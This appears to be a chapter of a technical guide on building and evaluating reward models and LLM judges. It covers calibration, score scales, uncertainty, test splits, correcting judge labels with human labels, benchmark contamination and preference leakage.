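To make a reward model respond to stated preferences, a developer can label the same two answers twice, reversing both the preference in the input and the winner the second time. A model that ignores the preference can't fit both labels, so training pushes it to use the preference. In the invented service, the team could mark each question as coming from a child or an adult and have the raters judge the answers for that reader.

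### What a prompted judge can do instead

A team can give a prompted judge a new criterion immediately, and good criteria can help a lot. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), five judges choosing between answers on the RubricBench benchmark averaged 57.4% without written criteria and 80.6% with criteria from a bank learned with one of the judges. The bank worked with all five, so a developer could build it once and keep it when the judge changes.

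The judges got no benefit from criteria they wrote themselves, averaging 57.3% with them. *RubricBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, also found that judges did worse with their own criteria than with ones written by people, and that extra computation didn't close the gap. The team's editors would therefore have to write the new criterion carefully themselves or learn it from labelled examples.

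Even a clear criterion may not have the intended effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed only the criterion for judging each answer. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

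Adding examples to the prompt can also make a judge less accurate. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples of judgements, its accuracy on PandaLM's test set fell from 75.8% to 64.9%. The older GPT-3.5 improved from 64.4% to 70.7% on the same set, but fell from 72.6% to 69.4% on JudgeLM's. Huang and colleagues write that added examples and written reasoning both improved these models by a large margin, but their figures for examples don't support this. Newer judges may use examples better, but an editor who adds one to the prompt should check that the verdicts improve.

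A pool doesn't solve the problem of opposed preferences either. The editors' 20 examples represent one idea of a good answer, so a child and a plumber would get the same ranking. The team could keep a separate pool for each kind of reader. Rating each pool would take perhaps a day, while a reward model would need thousands of new pairs. For separate pools to work, the judge would still have to rank answers differently depending on the pool.

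For answers from newer models, the prompted judge's main advantage is that the team can easily replace it. Singh and colleagues' untrained judges lost accuracy on strong answers too, and a pool of old examples gets worse at telling answers apart as they improve. But the team can switch to a better judge in an afternoon and add a few stronger examples, without labelling thousands of new pairs.

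## What do the reward model's scores mean?

Suppose a reward model gives an answer about bread a score of 4.2 and an answer about tenancy deposits a score of 1.0. The bread answer isn't necessarily better, because training on pairs of answers to the same question doesn't put answers to different questions on a common scale.

### What pairwise training leaves open

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same question. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the question x but not on the answer. Adding it to every score leaves the gap unchanged:

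[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The constant could be +3 for the bread question and −50 for the deposit question without changing any predicted preference, so more pairs can't determine it. Its value depends on the base model, the random starting weights of the output layer and other arbitrary details of training. Two reward models can therefore predict the same preference for every pair but differ on which question's answer scores higher.

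This is harmless in best-of-N sampling, which compares answers to one prompt. It causes problems when a developer applies the same cut-off to every prompt, such as sending all answers that score below 2 to an editor, or uses rejection sampling to keep the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In Lambert's example, rejection sampling of this kind kept two answers to one prompt and none to another, and differences in c(x) alone could produce such a result.

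Some developers add a penalty that keeps scores near zero. The version in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure uncertainty in reward models, squares the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their midpoint towards zero. This fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, but it also pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones towards the same midpoint. Regression on ratings largely avoids this problem.

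A single score isn't the probability that an answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for any application that needs that probability, such as deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model.

A reward model can score one answer above another even when readers value it less on average. Suppose 6 readers in 10 value answer A at 5 points and answer B at 4, while the other 4 value A at 0 and B at 4. B has the higher average value (4 against 3), but A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when preferences depend on something the model can't observe, and the pairs are drawn evenly, training ranks answers by their average chance of winning,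 not by their average value.

### Restoring a scale with reference answers

A small pool can supply the missing zero point if it contains answers to the same question. The reward model scores the new answer y and K reference answers, a_1 to a_K, and the developer reports the average predicted chance of beating them:

S(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, a_k))

This is the expected win rate against a set of anchors, with the reward model in place of the judge. c(x) appears in both scores, so it cancels out. In the example below, the editors have rated three reference answers to each question, giving them 2, 3 and 4 out of 5.

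| | Bread | Tenancy deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three references | 3.1, 3.9, 4.6 | −1.2, −0.6, 0.1 |
| Score of the new answer | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Chance of beating each reference | 75%, 57%, 40% | 90%, 83%, 71% |
| Average | 58% | 81% |

The deposit answer has the lower raw score but does better against its references. The comparison is fair only because the editors gave both sets of references the same ratings. An answer can easily beat three weak references. If it is far better than all of them, the average saturates, as it does with a judge.

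The editors' existing pool can't do this for most questions, since its 20 examples answer other questions. A fixed language model could write the references instead. *InfAlign* (2024) did something similar to check a reward model trained on a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness. It scored 100 answers from a reference policy for each of 10 prompts and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. For most prompts, the scores did not track the ranks as they would have in a calibrated model, and the size of the mismatch varied between prompts.

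A rank avoids this problem because shifting or stretching a prompt's scores doesn't change it. But a rank only compares an answer with the reference policy's answers, and one that beats 90% of a weak model's answers may still be poor, so the editors would need to rate at least a sample of the references. Writing references for every new question also takes more work than scoring the answer, so the method best suits common questions and fixed sets of training prompts.

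### Calibration and discrimination

Reference answers give scores a common meaning only if the predicted chances of winning are calibrated, meaning that they match how often answers actually win. Among pairs where the reward model gives its favoured answer an 80% chance of winning, raters should choose that answer 80% of the time. A developer needs many pairs to check this, because each pair yields only a win or a loss.

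Discrimination is the ability to rank better answers above worse ones, whatever the scale of the scores. For pairs, it is measured by accuracy. For cases with a yes-or-no outcome, a common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

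A reward model can be well calibrated but poor at ranking answers, or the reverse. If it gives each answer in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. If it always gives the answer it scores higher a 99% chance and is right 80% of the time, it ranks answers fairly well but is badly overconfident.

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The developer sorts predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots the average prediction in each bin against how often the prediction came true. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

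ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |observed frequency in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Preference datasets usually list the preferred answer first, so a developer who records only the predicted chance that the first answer wins will find that it wins 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* solves this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. The developer can instead record only the probability of the answer the model favours, which is always at least 50%, and check how often that answer was the preferred one.

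### Correcting overconfidence

Suppose the reward model assigns one answer a 0.9 chance of being preferred in each of 100 pairs, but the editors prefer that answer in only 70. The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on these pairs.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.9 chance corresponds to a score gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and a 0.7 chance corresponds to log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing the gap by 2.20/0.85, about 2.6, turns the predicted 0.9 into 0.7. This correction is called temperature scaling, and the divisor is the temperature. If the team divides every score by 2.6, the probabilities change, but accuracy stays the same because the answers keep their order.

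A hundred pairs are too few to set the temperature precisely. The margin of error on 70 out of 100 is about 9 points, so the temperature could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.9. Developers normally use more held-out pairs, covering all levels of confidence, and choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss.

One temperature isn't enough if the error varies by topic. Suppose 50 of the 100 pairs were about school science, where the model was right 45 times, and 50 were about tenancy law, where it was right 25 times. The original prediction of 90% was correct for science. After the correction, the model predicts 70% on both topics, which is 20 points too low for science and 20 points too high for law, although the diagram for all 100 pairs looks perfect. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two weather forecasts that each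 give a 30% chance of rain. If it rains 20% of the time after one and 40% after the other, the forecasts look calibrated when pooled.

The team could fit a separate temperature for each topic, but would need to collect labelled pairs for each one. Even then, temperature scaling can't calibrate the model on a topic where it is right less than half the time, because every positive temperature leaves its confidence in the favoured answer above 50%.

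A single divisor cannot correct errors related to length. Suppose the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of the longer answer in every pair. The gap is then 0.5 too wide when the longer answer scores higher and 0.5 too narrow when the shorter one does, but a single divisor would either narrow both gaps or widen both. Subtracting the 0.5 would fix both, but it would also change the winner in some close pairs, so it would correct the ranking as well as the probabilities.

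For the same reason, a temperature fitted to one language model's answers may be wrong for a newer model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), LeVine, Pikus and colleagues measured how a reward model's calibration changes when its inputs change. They tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, which resembled its training data. They then machine-translated the original posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

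| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The reward model was already poorly calibrated on familiar material. Translating the summaries made this worse because its accuracy fell by almost 7 points while its confidence hardly fell. If we assume the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 87% on the English summaries and 86% on the translated ones. Machine translation may also have blurred some differences between summaries, in which case the original labels no longer fully applied.

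In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced a growing share of the words. As they scrambled the summaries, accuracy fell first and confidence fell later, so calibration was worst on slightly scrambled summaries and best on badly scrambled ones, where it was better than on the originals. Good calibration on near-nonsense has little practical value, and the researchers don't claim that scrambling represents a real change in material. Still, the result is a reason to worry more about slightly unfamiliar answers than about bizarre ones. Scrambling the posts had much less effect, even when they were completely random, which suggests that the model judged the summaries largely without reference to the posts.

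They also tried to detect unfamiliar material from the raw scores, expecting both answers in an unfamiliar pair to score low. This method distinguished translated summaries from English ones with an AUC of 0.73, and translated posts from English ones with an AUC of 0.63, so it would miss many cases or raise many false alarms. This may be partly because the method relies on the absolute level of the scores, which pairwise training doesn't determine.

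Newer reward models look better calibrated, although the tests differ. *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 10% on RewardBench for four kinds of model trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback. But the researchers had already discarded any settings with a calibration error above 5% on UltraFeedback's validation pairs, so the models were selected partly for good calibration. The smaller models gave many predictions close to 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%.

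*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model with 32 billion parameters that predicts probabilities for rating levels. Its calibration error on RewardBench was 10.6%, or 5.2% with an additional training method, compared with 26.7% for the baseline, Qwen2.5 32B. These figures are for sorting answers into bad, normal and good, so they aren't comparable with errors measured on pairs of answers.

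For each Bradley-Terry model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, Thies and colleagues converted the model's scores for four answers into the probability that each answer was the best. They found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. Some of this correlation is automatic, because among models that are always nearly certain, the more accurate ones have lower calibration error even if their confidence carries no information.

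The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and weakest for maths and for following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in maths and instruction-following because one small error can ruin an answer. None of these newer tests changes the material step by step, the way LeVine and colleagues did, so we learn less from them about how calibration fails.

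One likely cause of overconfidence is training on hard labels, which set no limit on the gap, as soft labels do.

### Teaching a model its judge's scale

Sometimes a model can already distinguish good answers from bad ones and only needs to learn the scale. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict the scores a judge would give their answers. After each answer, the model scores it from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the judge, GPT-5.4, scores the same answer on the same scales.

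The researchers use "calibration" to mean how close the model's scores are to the judge's, not whether probabilities match frequencies. Their measure is (1 − e/9)², where e is the average error in points, so 1 is a perfect match. With only a few examples in its prompt, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters reached 0.632 on held-out prompts, an average error of roughly 1.8 points.

Training alternated between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good answers and for marking its own answers accurately. In the second, the researchers trained the model on the judge's marks, but computed the loss only on the digits of those marks so that this step wouldn't directly change how the model wrote its answers. They repeated the cycle 15 times on 160 prompts. For comparison, they trained another copy with reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 prompts. Two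 judges that weren't used in training then marked the answers.

| Judge | Before training | Reinforcement learning alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, used in training | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.651 | 0.670 | 0.709 |

The gain was 0.099 with the training judge, 0.085 with Claude and 0.058 with Gemini, so the model learned more than the training judge's marking patterns. It also did more than predict the judge's usual mark, since it stayed accurate on very high and very low marks, where the untrained model did worse.

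The model went through the 160 prompts 15 times, and the judge marked new answers each time, so training took more compute than the number of prompts suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only once and used no human raters. The three judges may share biases, such as a preference for a particular style, and a model that learned those biases would look well calibrated according to all three.

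### Closer agreement without better ranking

Pawelek's *Distillation by Prompt* is a useful warning about what agreement with a teacher measures. The task was to screen bank statements for a lender that offers small instalment loans. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a summary of each applicant's transactions and gave a score from 0 to 10. The student was an open Google Gemma model that could run on the lender's own hardware, so personal data would not have to be sent to an outside company.

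Pawelek ran the teacher and student models on the same applications and looked for cases where their scores differed by more than 2 points. He grouped the patterns the student had missed into five checks and added them to its written rubric. One check requires a score of 3 or lower if the applicant has loans from five or more lenders at once. This passed the teacher's knowledge to the student in writing, without changing the student's weights.

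He then compared the scores with human underwriters' decisions on 140 applications, 37 of which had led to a loan.

| Model | Same score as teacher | Within 2 points | Average difference from teacher | AUC against underwriters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, original rubric | 25% | 74% | +1.36 | 0.743 |
| Student, with the five checks | 50% | 91% | −0.34 | 0.708 |
| Teacher | – | – | – | 0.742 |

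Exact agreement with the teacher doubled, but the student got no better at ranking applicants. Its AUC fell slightly, though the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.102 to +0.033, so the drop may be chance. The original student already ranked applicants as well as the teacher did. It mainly used a different part of the scale, and the checks moved its scores closer to the teacher's.

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank applicants. On a larger set of 12,884 applications, Pawelek found an AUC of 0.645, which stayed the same when he added 2 to every score, multiplied the scores by 10 or squared them. Grouping the scores into three broad bands lowered the AUC to 0.601, because applicants in the same band were tied. Adding 2 to every score can, however, destroy agreement with a teacher, even though the applicants stay in the same order.

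A shared scale is still valuable because if the lender approves every score above a certain level, it can replace the teacher with the student and keep the same cut-off. But we can infer little from the result about what the student would have learned if Pawelek had trained its weights on the teacher's scores. That training could also change the student's ranking.

The evidence is also limited because Pawelek published the paper on his own website and the test covers one product at one lender. The underwriters' decisions don't prove who would have repaid a loan, and some of the applications that didn't lead to a loan came from people who dropped out. The AUC also depended heavily on the length of the bank statement. In the larger set, it was 0.728 for the shortest quarter of statements and 0.614 for the longest, so a team that reported only the overall figure would miss how much worse the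 model was on long statements.

In the invented service, the editors should therefore compare the student's scores with the judge's before they replace the judge, to see whether their old cut-offs still work. They also need their own judgements to find out whether the student ranks answers well.

### Too little data or real disagreement?

Even a well-calibrated probability doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. Suppose the reward model gives each of two answers about bread a 50% chance of being preferred because one uses an analogy and the editors are evenly split on analogies. Ten thousand more labels from the same editors would leave the probability at 50%. If the model makes the same prediction for two answers about heat pumps, that may be because its training data didn't cover the subject, and a few hundred labels on heat pumps could move the prediction to 90%. Researchers call the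 first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

An ensemble is the most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The developer trains several reward models on the same ratings from different random starting points, sometimes giving each a different sample of the data. The models should give similar predictions where the ratings are enough to determine the score, and are more likely to differ where there are few relevant ratings. To save compute, the models can share one base model and differ only in a small output network or a set of added weights.

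The undetermined constant can distort this measure too. Suppose one model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5, and another scores them 7.0 and 5.5. The gap is 1.5 in both cases, so both models give the first answer the same 82% chance of being preferred. But the standard deviation of the first answer's two scores is 3.5, which wrongly suggests great uncertainty. A developer can avoid this by measuring the spread of the gaps instead, or by adding the penalty that keeps scores near zero. *RewardUQ* describes the penalty as a crucial step that developers often overlook.

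Once the scores are centred, a developer can give each answer a range, such as its average score plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the ranges of two answers don't overlap, the ensemble's ranking of them counts as confident. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, and none was consistently best. Starting from a base model that had already been trained as a reward model helped a lot, especially when the developer kept the base model's weights fixed.

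The reward models in an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. They learn from the same ratings and often start from the same base model, so they can have the same biases.

A reward model can represent disagreement among raters by predicting a distribution for each answer's score instead of a single number. One version predicts an average and a standard deviation. If two answers have average scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the first would normally have an 82% chance of winning. If each score also has a standard deviation of 1.5, the chance falls to about 71%, and it approaches 50% as the standard deviations grow. A distribution over rating levels can show more detail, such as the difference between an answer that everyone rates 3 and one that half the raters rate 5 and half rate 1. A single score may be the same for both.

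The predicted spread still mixes several things, including differences in taste and careless clicks. These two are hard to separate when each pair has only one label or a majority vote. They are easier to separate when each pair has several labels and a record of who gave each one.

An ensemble can also represent disagreement among annotators if the developer trains it to. Thies and colleagues describe work by Halpern and colleagues, who trained ensembles of reward models to match how annotators were divided. If 70% of annotators prefer answer A, the ensemble's prediction should reflect that 70%. A split among these models means that people disagree, while a split in an ordinary ensemble usually means that the models need more data.

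The invented team can use this distinction to decide where to spend its labelling budget. If an ordinary ensemble's members make different predictions about heat pumps, the team should buy labels on heat pumps. If they all predict 50% for the two bread answers, more of the same labels won't help, and the editors have to decide whether they want analogies or would accept either answer.

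## How should the reward model be tested on data it has not seen?

To test a reward model, a developer needs held-out data, meaning rated examples not used in training or in any design decision. The easiest way to get some is to shuffle all the labelled pairs and set a tenth aside. Testing on these pairs shows whether the model has merely memorised individual labels. It is a much weaker guide to how the model will do on next month's questions, because almost everything in the test pairs also appears in the training pairs.

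### What a random split hides

Suppose raters scored four answers to each question, which gives six pairs per question. If the developer randomly sets aside a tenth of the pairs for testing, the chance that a test pair's question has its other five pairs in the test set too is about 1 in 100,000. So the model has almost certainly trained on the question, and usually on both answers. If the training pairs show that A beats C and C beats B, the model can rank A above B without having learned anything that applies to other questions.

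The training and test data also share the same raters and the same language models that wrote the answers. If one editor dislikes bullet points, a reward model that has learned her dislike will be more accurate on the test pairs she labelled, but it would be less accurate on pairs labelled by an editor who likes them.

The remedy is to hold out whole groups. Each kind of group supports a different claim.

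| What the developer holds out | What a good result shows |
|---|---|
| Every pair for certain questions | The model can judge new questions, for the same raters and the same answer-writing models |
| Every label from certain raters | The model's standard isn't peculiar to the people who trained it |
| Every answer from certain language models | The model can judge a writer it hasn't met |
| Everything after a certain date | The model should work in the near future, if things keep changing at the same pace |

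A split by question has to treat paraphrases, such as "Why does bread rise?" and "What makes dough rise?", as one question. A split by rater needs a record of who gave each label, which many datasets lack. It also needs new test pairs, because otherwise the result mostly shows how often the old and new raters agree. A split by generating model requires removing every training pair that contains an answer from the held-out model. This can remove many pairs, but a random split would miss the drops in performance that Singh and colleagues measured on newer models' answers.

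Splitting the data by date comes closest to real use, and Fein and colleagues did this for their stories. However, questions, writers and tastes can all change at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in accuracy. The base model's pretraining data may also include an older test. For this reason, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before its base model.

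### Whose verdict counts as correct?

If the test labels come from the teacher judge, the test measures how closely the student reproduces the judge's ratings. This helps a team that wants to keep its old cut-offs, but a student that avoids one of the judge's mistakes scores lower for it, and adding more labels from the judge doesn't fix this.

A model judge may have produced most of a test set's labels even when this isn't obvious. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes tests on 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper states that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model's labels.

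Labels from new human raters can reveal the teacher's mistakes, but people disagree, so no reward model will match every label. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena. The best reward model tested matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of judge models matched 68.6%. These figures are less poor than they look, because each pair has only one visitor's vote. A developer can have two people label the same 100 pairs and compare the reward model's accuracy with their rate of agreement.

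The last thing to test is whether the scores are useful. Pawelek's student came to agree much more closely with its teacher without getting better at ranking applicants. Accuracy on pairs can mislead in a similar way. Best-of-16 sampling uses only the answer with the highest score, so a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still select bad answers if it sometimes scores them very highly. The only sure test is to use the scores for their intended purpose and have people judge the results.

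### How many pairs are enough?

For n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a reward model is 75% accurate, testing it on 200 pairs gives a margin of error of 6 percentage points, and testing it on the 2,480 pairs in Fein and colleagues' test set gives 1.7. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

Pairs that share a question aren't independent. A reward model that misunderstands a question about deposits will probably get several of its pairs wrong. If each question has m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between being right on one of them and being right on another, the number of independent pairs that would carry the same information is:

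n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten pairs per question and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 2,000 pairs carry as much information as about 700 independent ones. The simple formula gives a margin of error of 1.9 points, but the true margin is 3.2. Spreading the same 2,000 labels over 2,000 questions would avoid this loss, so a test set with many questions and one pair each is better than one with a few questions and many pairs, though it is more expensive to collect. Raters cause the same problem, because if three editors label everything, adding more pairs won't show how a fourth would judge.

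When a developer compares two reward models, it helps to test both on the same pairs and look only at the pairs where exactly one model is right. Suppose the models score 76% and 74% on 2,000 independent pairs. If we treat the two results as separate samples, the margin of error on the difference is 2.7 points, and the gap could easily be chance. If we instead compare the models pair by pair, and exactly one is right on only 10% of the pairs, the margin is 1.4 points and the gap is probably real.

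A test set used to pick the best of many reward models no longer gives a fair estimate of the winner's accuracy. If 20 models are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the top scorer on 200 pairs will get about 81%. The developer needs fresh pairs to find out that it's no better than the rest.

### Stretching a small number of human labels

Human labels are slow to collect and judge labels are cheap, so it's tempting to use a lot of judge labels and correct them with a few human ones. Prediction-powered inference is a general method for doing this. In its simplest form, the developer takes the result on the large judge-labelled set and adds the average gap between people and the judge on a small set that both have labelled:

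corrected accuracy = judge's figure (large set) + [people's figure − judge's figure] (small set)

Suppose the invented team's student matches the judge on 88% of 4,000 test pairs. The editors label a random 200 of these pairs. On those 200, the student matches the judge 87% of the time and the editors 75% of the time. The corrected accuracy is 88 + (75 − 87) = 76%, so the uncorrected figure was 12 points too high.

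The correction removes the bias, but it may not make the estimate more precise. If the judge and the editors disagreed on 40 of the 200 pairs, the margin of error is still about 6 points, the same as with the editors' labels alone. If they had disagreed on only 16 pairs, with the student still right about 75% of the time, the margin would be about 4 points. The editors alone would need to label more than 400 pairs to match that.

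Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, based on two error rates. Let q1 be the chance that the judge accepts a choice people accept, and q0 the chance that it rejects a choice people reject. If the judge accepts a share p of all choices, the estimate of the true share is:

(p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.7, a judge that accepts 54% of choices implies a true figure of (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 40%. This judge's acceptance rate is too high when the true figure is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%. This bias can therefore make the gap between a weak model and a strong one look smaller than it is.

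The two corrections give different results when the small set doesn't resemble the large one. Suppose the editors labelled their sample last year, when the student was right 75% of the time, and it is now right 50% of the time on harder questions. With the error rates above, the judge's figure last year was also 75%, so the first method makes no correction and now reports 60%. The second method gets 50%, because it needs only the judge's two error rates to stay the same. But a judge that is good on bread and bad on tenancy law will have different error rates when the mix of subjects changes, and the team would need human labels for each subject. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of answers.

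A distilled student shares many of its teacher's mistakes, so the teacher will often accept its wrong choices, and q0 will be low. The team therefore has to measure q0 and q1 on this student's own choices rather than take them from a general test of the judge. As q0 + q1 approaches 1, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes useless.

Lee and colleagues' formulas imply that a judge whose two error rates are equal must be right more than 85% of the time to save human labour, even with unlimited judge labels. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps if the true figure lies between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was good enough, so whether a judge saves labour depends on the task as well as on the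 judge.

For the invented team, 200 human labels on test pairs are probably a better choice than a correction, at least until the team knows how often its judge and editors agree. It should not report the judge's figure with an ordinary margin of error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the judge's bias was substantial, intervals computed this way never contained the true win rate, while corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

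### How test material leaks into training

Even a careful split fails if the test questions reach the training data by another route. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward*, which preceded Skywork-Reward-V2. One of the models ranked first on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then told the team that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the benchmark.

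The overlapping prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset made by giving a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening of a user's turn and letting it write the question. Nobody had copied them from the test. The maintainers suspect that the model had seen the prompts in training and reproduced them. This is plausible because some RewardBench prompts come from older datasets that developers have widely used for training, but the cause is unconfirmed.

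The maintainers supplied a script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words or word fragments. It gave these counts:

| Dataset | Training prompts that overlap | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first version | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork, corrected version | 445 | 460 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |

Liu and colleagues removed the overlapping pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained. The smaller model's score rose from 92.5% to 93.1% and the larger one's from 93.8% to 94.3%. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. A pair can share a prompt with the benchmark but have different answers or a different preference, and the team suspects that many of the removed pairs trained the models toward preferences that differed from the benchmark's. The retraining also used a validation set to decide when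 to stop, which may have raised the scores a little.

The correction removed 92% of the overlapping training prompts, but more than two-thirds of the affected test prompts still had at least one match. Errors like this also spread, because developers build on one another's data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a later reward model that scored 95.0% on RewardBench and learned from a relabelled copy of the corrected Skywork pairs. Any overlap left in those pairs would have passed into the copy.

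A developer can run a similar check before training, but a loose rule throws out prompts that share only stock phrases with the test set. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removes a training prompt if it matches a test prompt exactly, or if the two share both a run of words and something specific, such as a title or a name. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. No rule based on shared words will catch a thorough paraphrase.

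A judge's preferences can also leak, even when the training and test sets share no questions. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the copies against one another.

The leakage score measures how much higher a copy's win rate is under its own teacher than its average under both teachers. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other copy's teacher judges, its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score for a pair of teachers is the mean of this excess over both copies. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama.

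The near-zero score shows that GPT-4o and Llama agreed about the two copies, but it can't detect any bias they might share, because it compares the judges with each other and not with people. A second judge from another company is therefore a useful check on the first, but it can't replace human labels.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers and how the small model learned from its teacher.

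| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Judge from the same series as the writer | 8.9% |
| Judge from the same company, different series | 2.8% |
| Judge only chose between answers for training | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers appeared only as examples in the prompt | −2.7% |

A distilled reward model usually learns from a judge's choices, not its prose, so the 5.2% is the most relevant figure. But that figure comes from training a policy, and the effect on a reward model may be larger or smaller. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests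 that style explains about half of the effect.

*RewardBench 2* found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. A test whose answers all come from one family would therefore favour some reward models over others.

### Does a benchmark score predict a better policy?

Testing a reward model by training a policy on it takes a lot of compute, so most developers look at benchmark accuracy first. Frick and colleagues checked whether that works, using their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It combines the Chatbot Arena votes with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers, each with 32 responses from one model.

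Nine well-regarded reward models each scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each model's scores were turned into a set of preference pairs, which was used to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the trained copies without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of how well the policies performed, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weakness. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with policy performance. Training with the larger Skywork model, which had led that benchmark, produced a policy with an Arena score of 1173, compared with 1178 before training. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the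 training had no measurable benefit.

With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual formula, and the researchers picked the best predictor from many. The benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes also came from the same website. The result is good evidence that a test should use the people and questions the developer cares about, but weaker evidence that this benchmark will predict success elsewhere.

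*RewardBench 2* covers more reward models and two uses. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, and a reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. The researchers also tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated with best-of-16 performance at 0.87. The researchers deliberately used a weak policy, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model hardly mattered. A developer with a strong policy should expect a weaker correlation.

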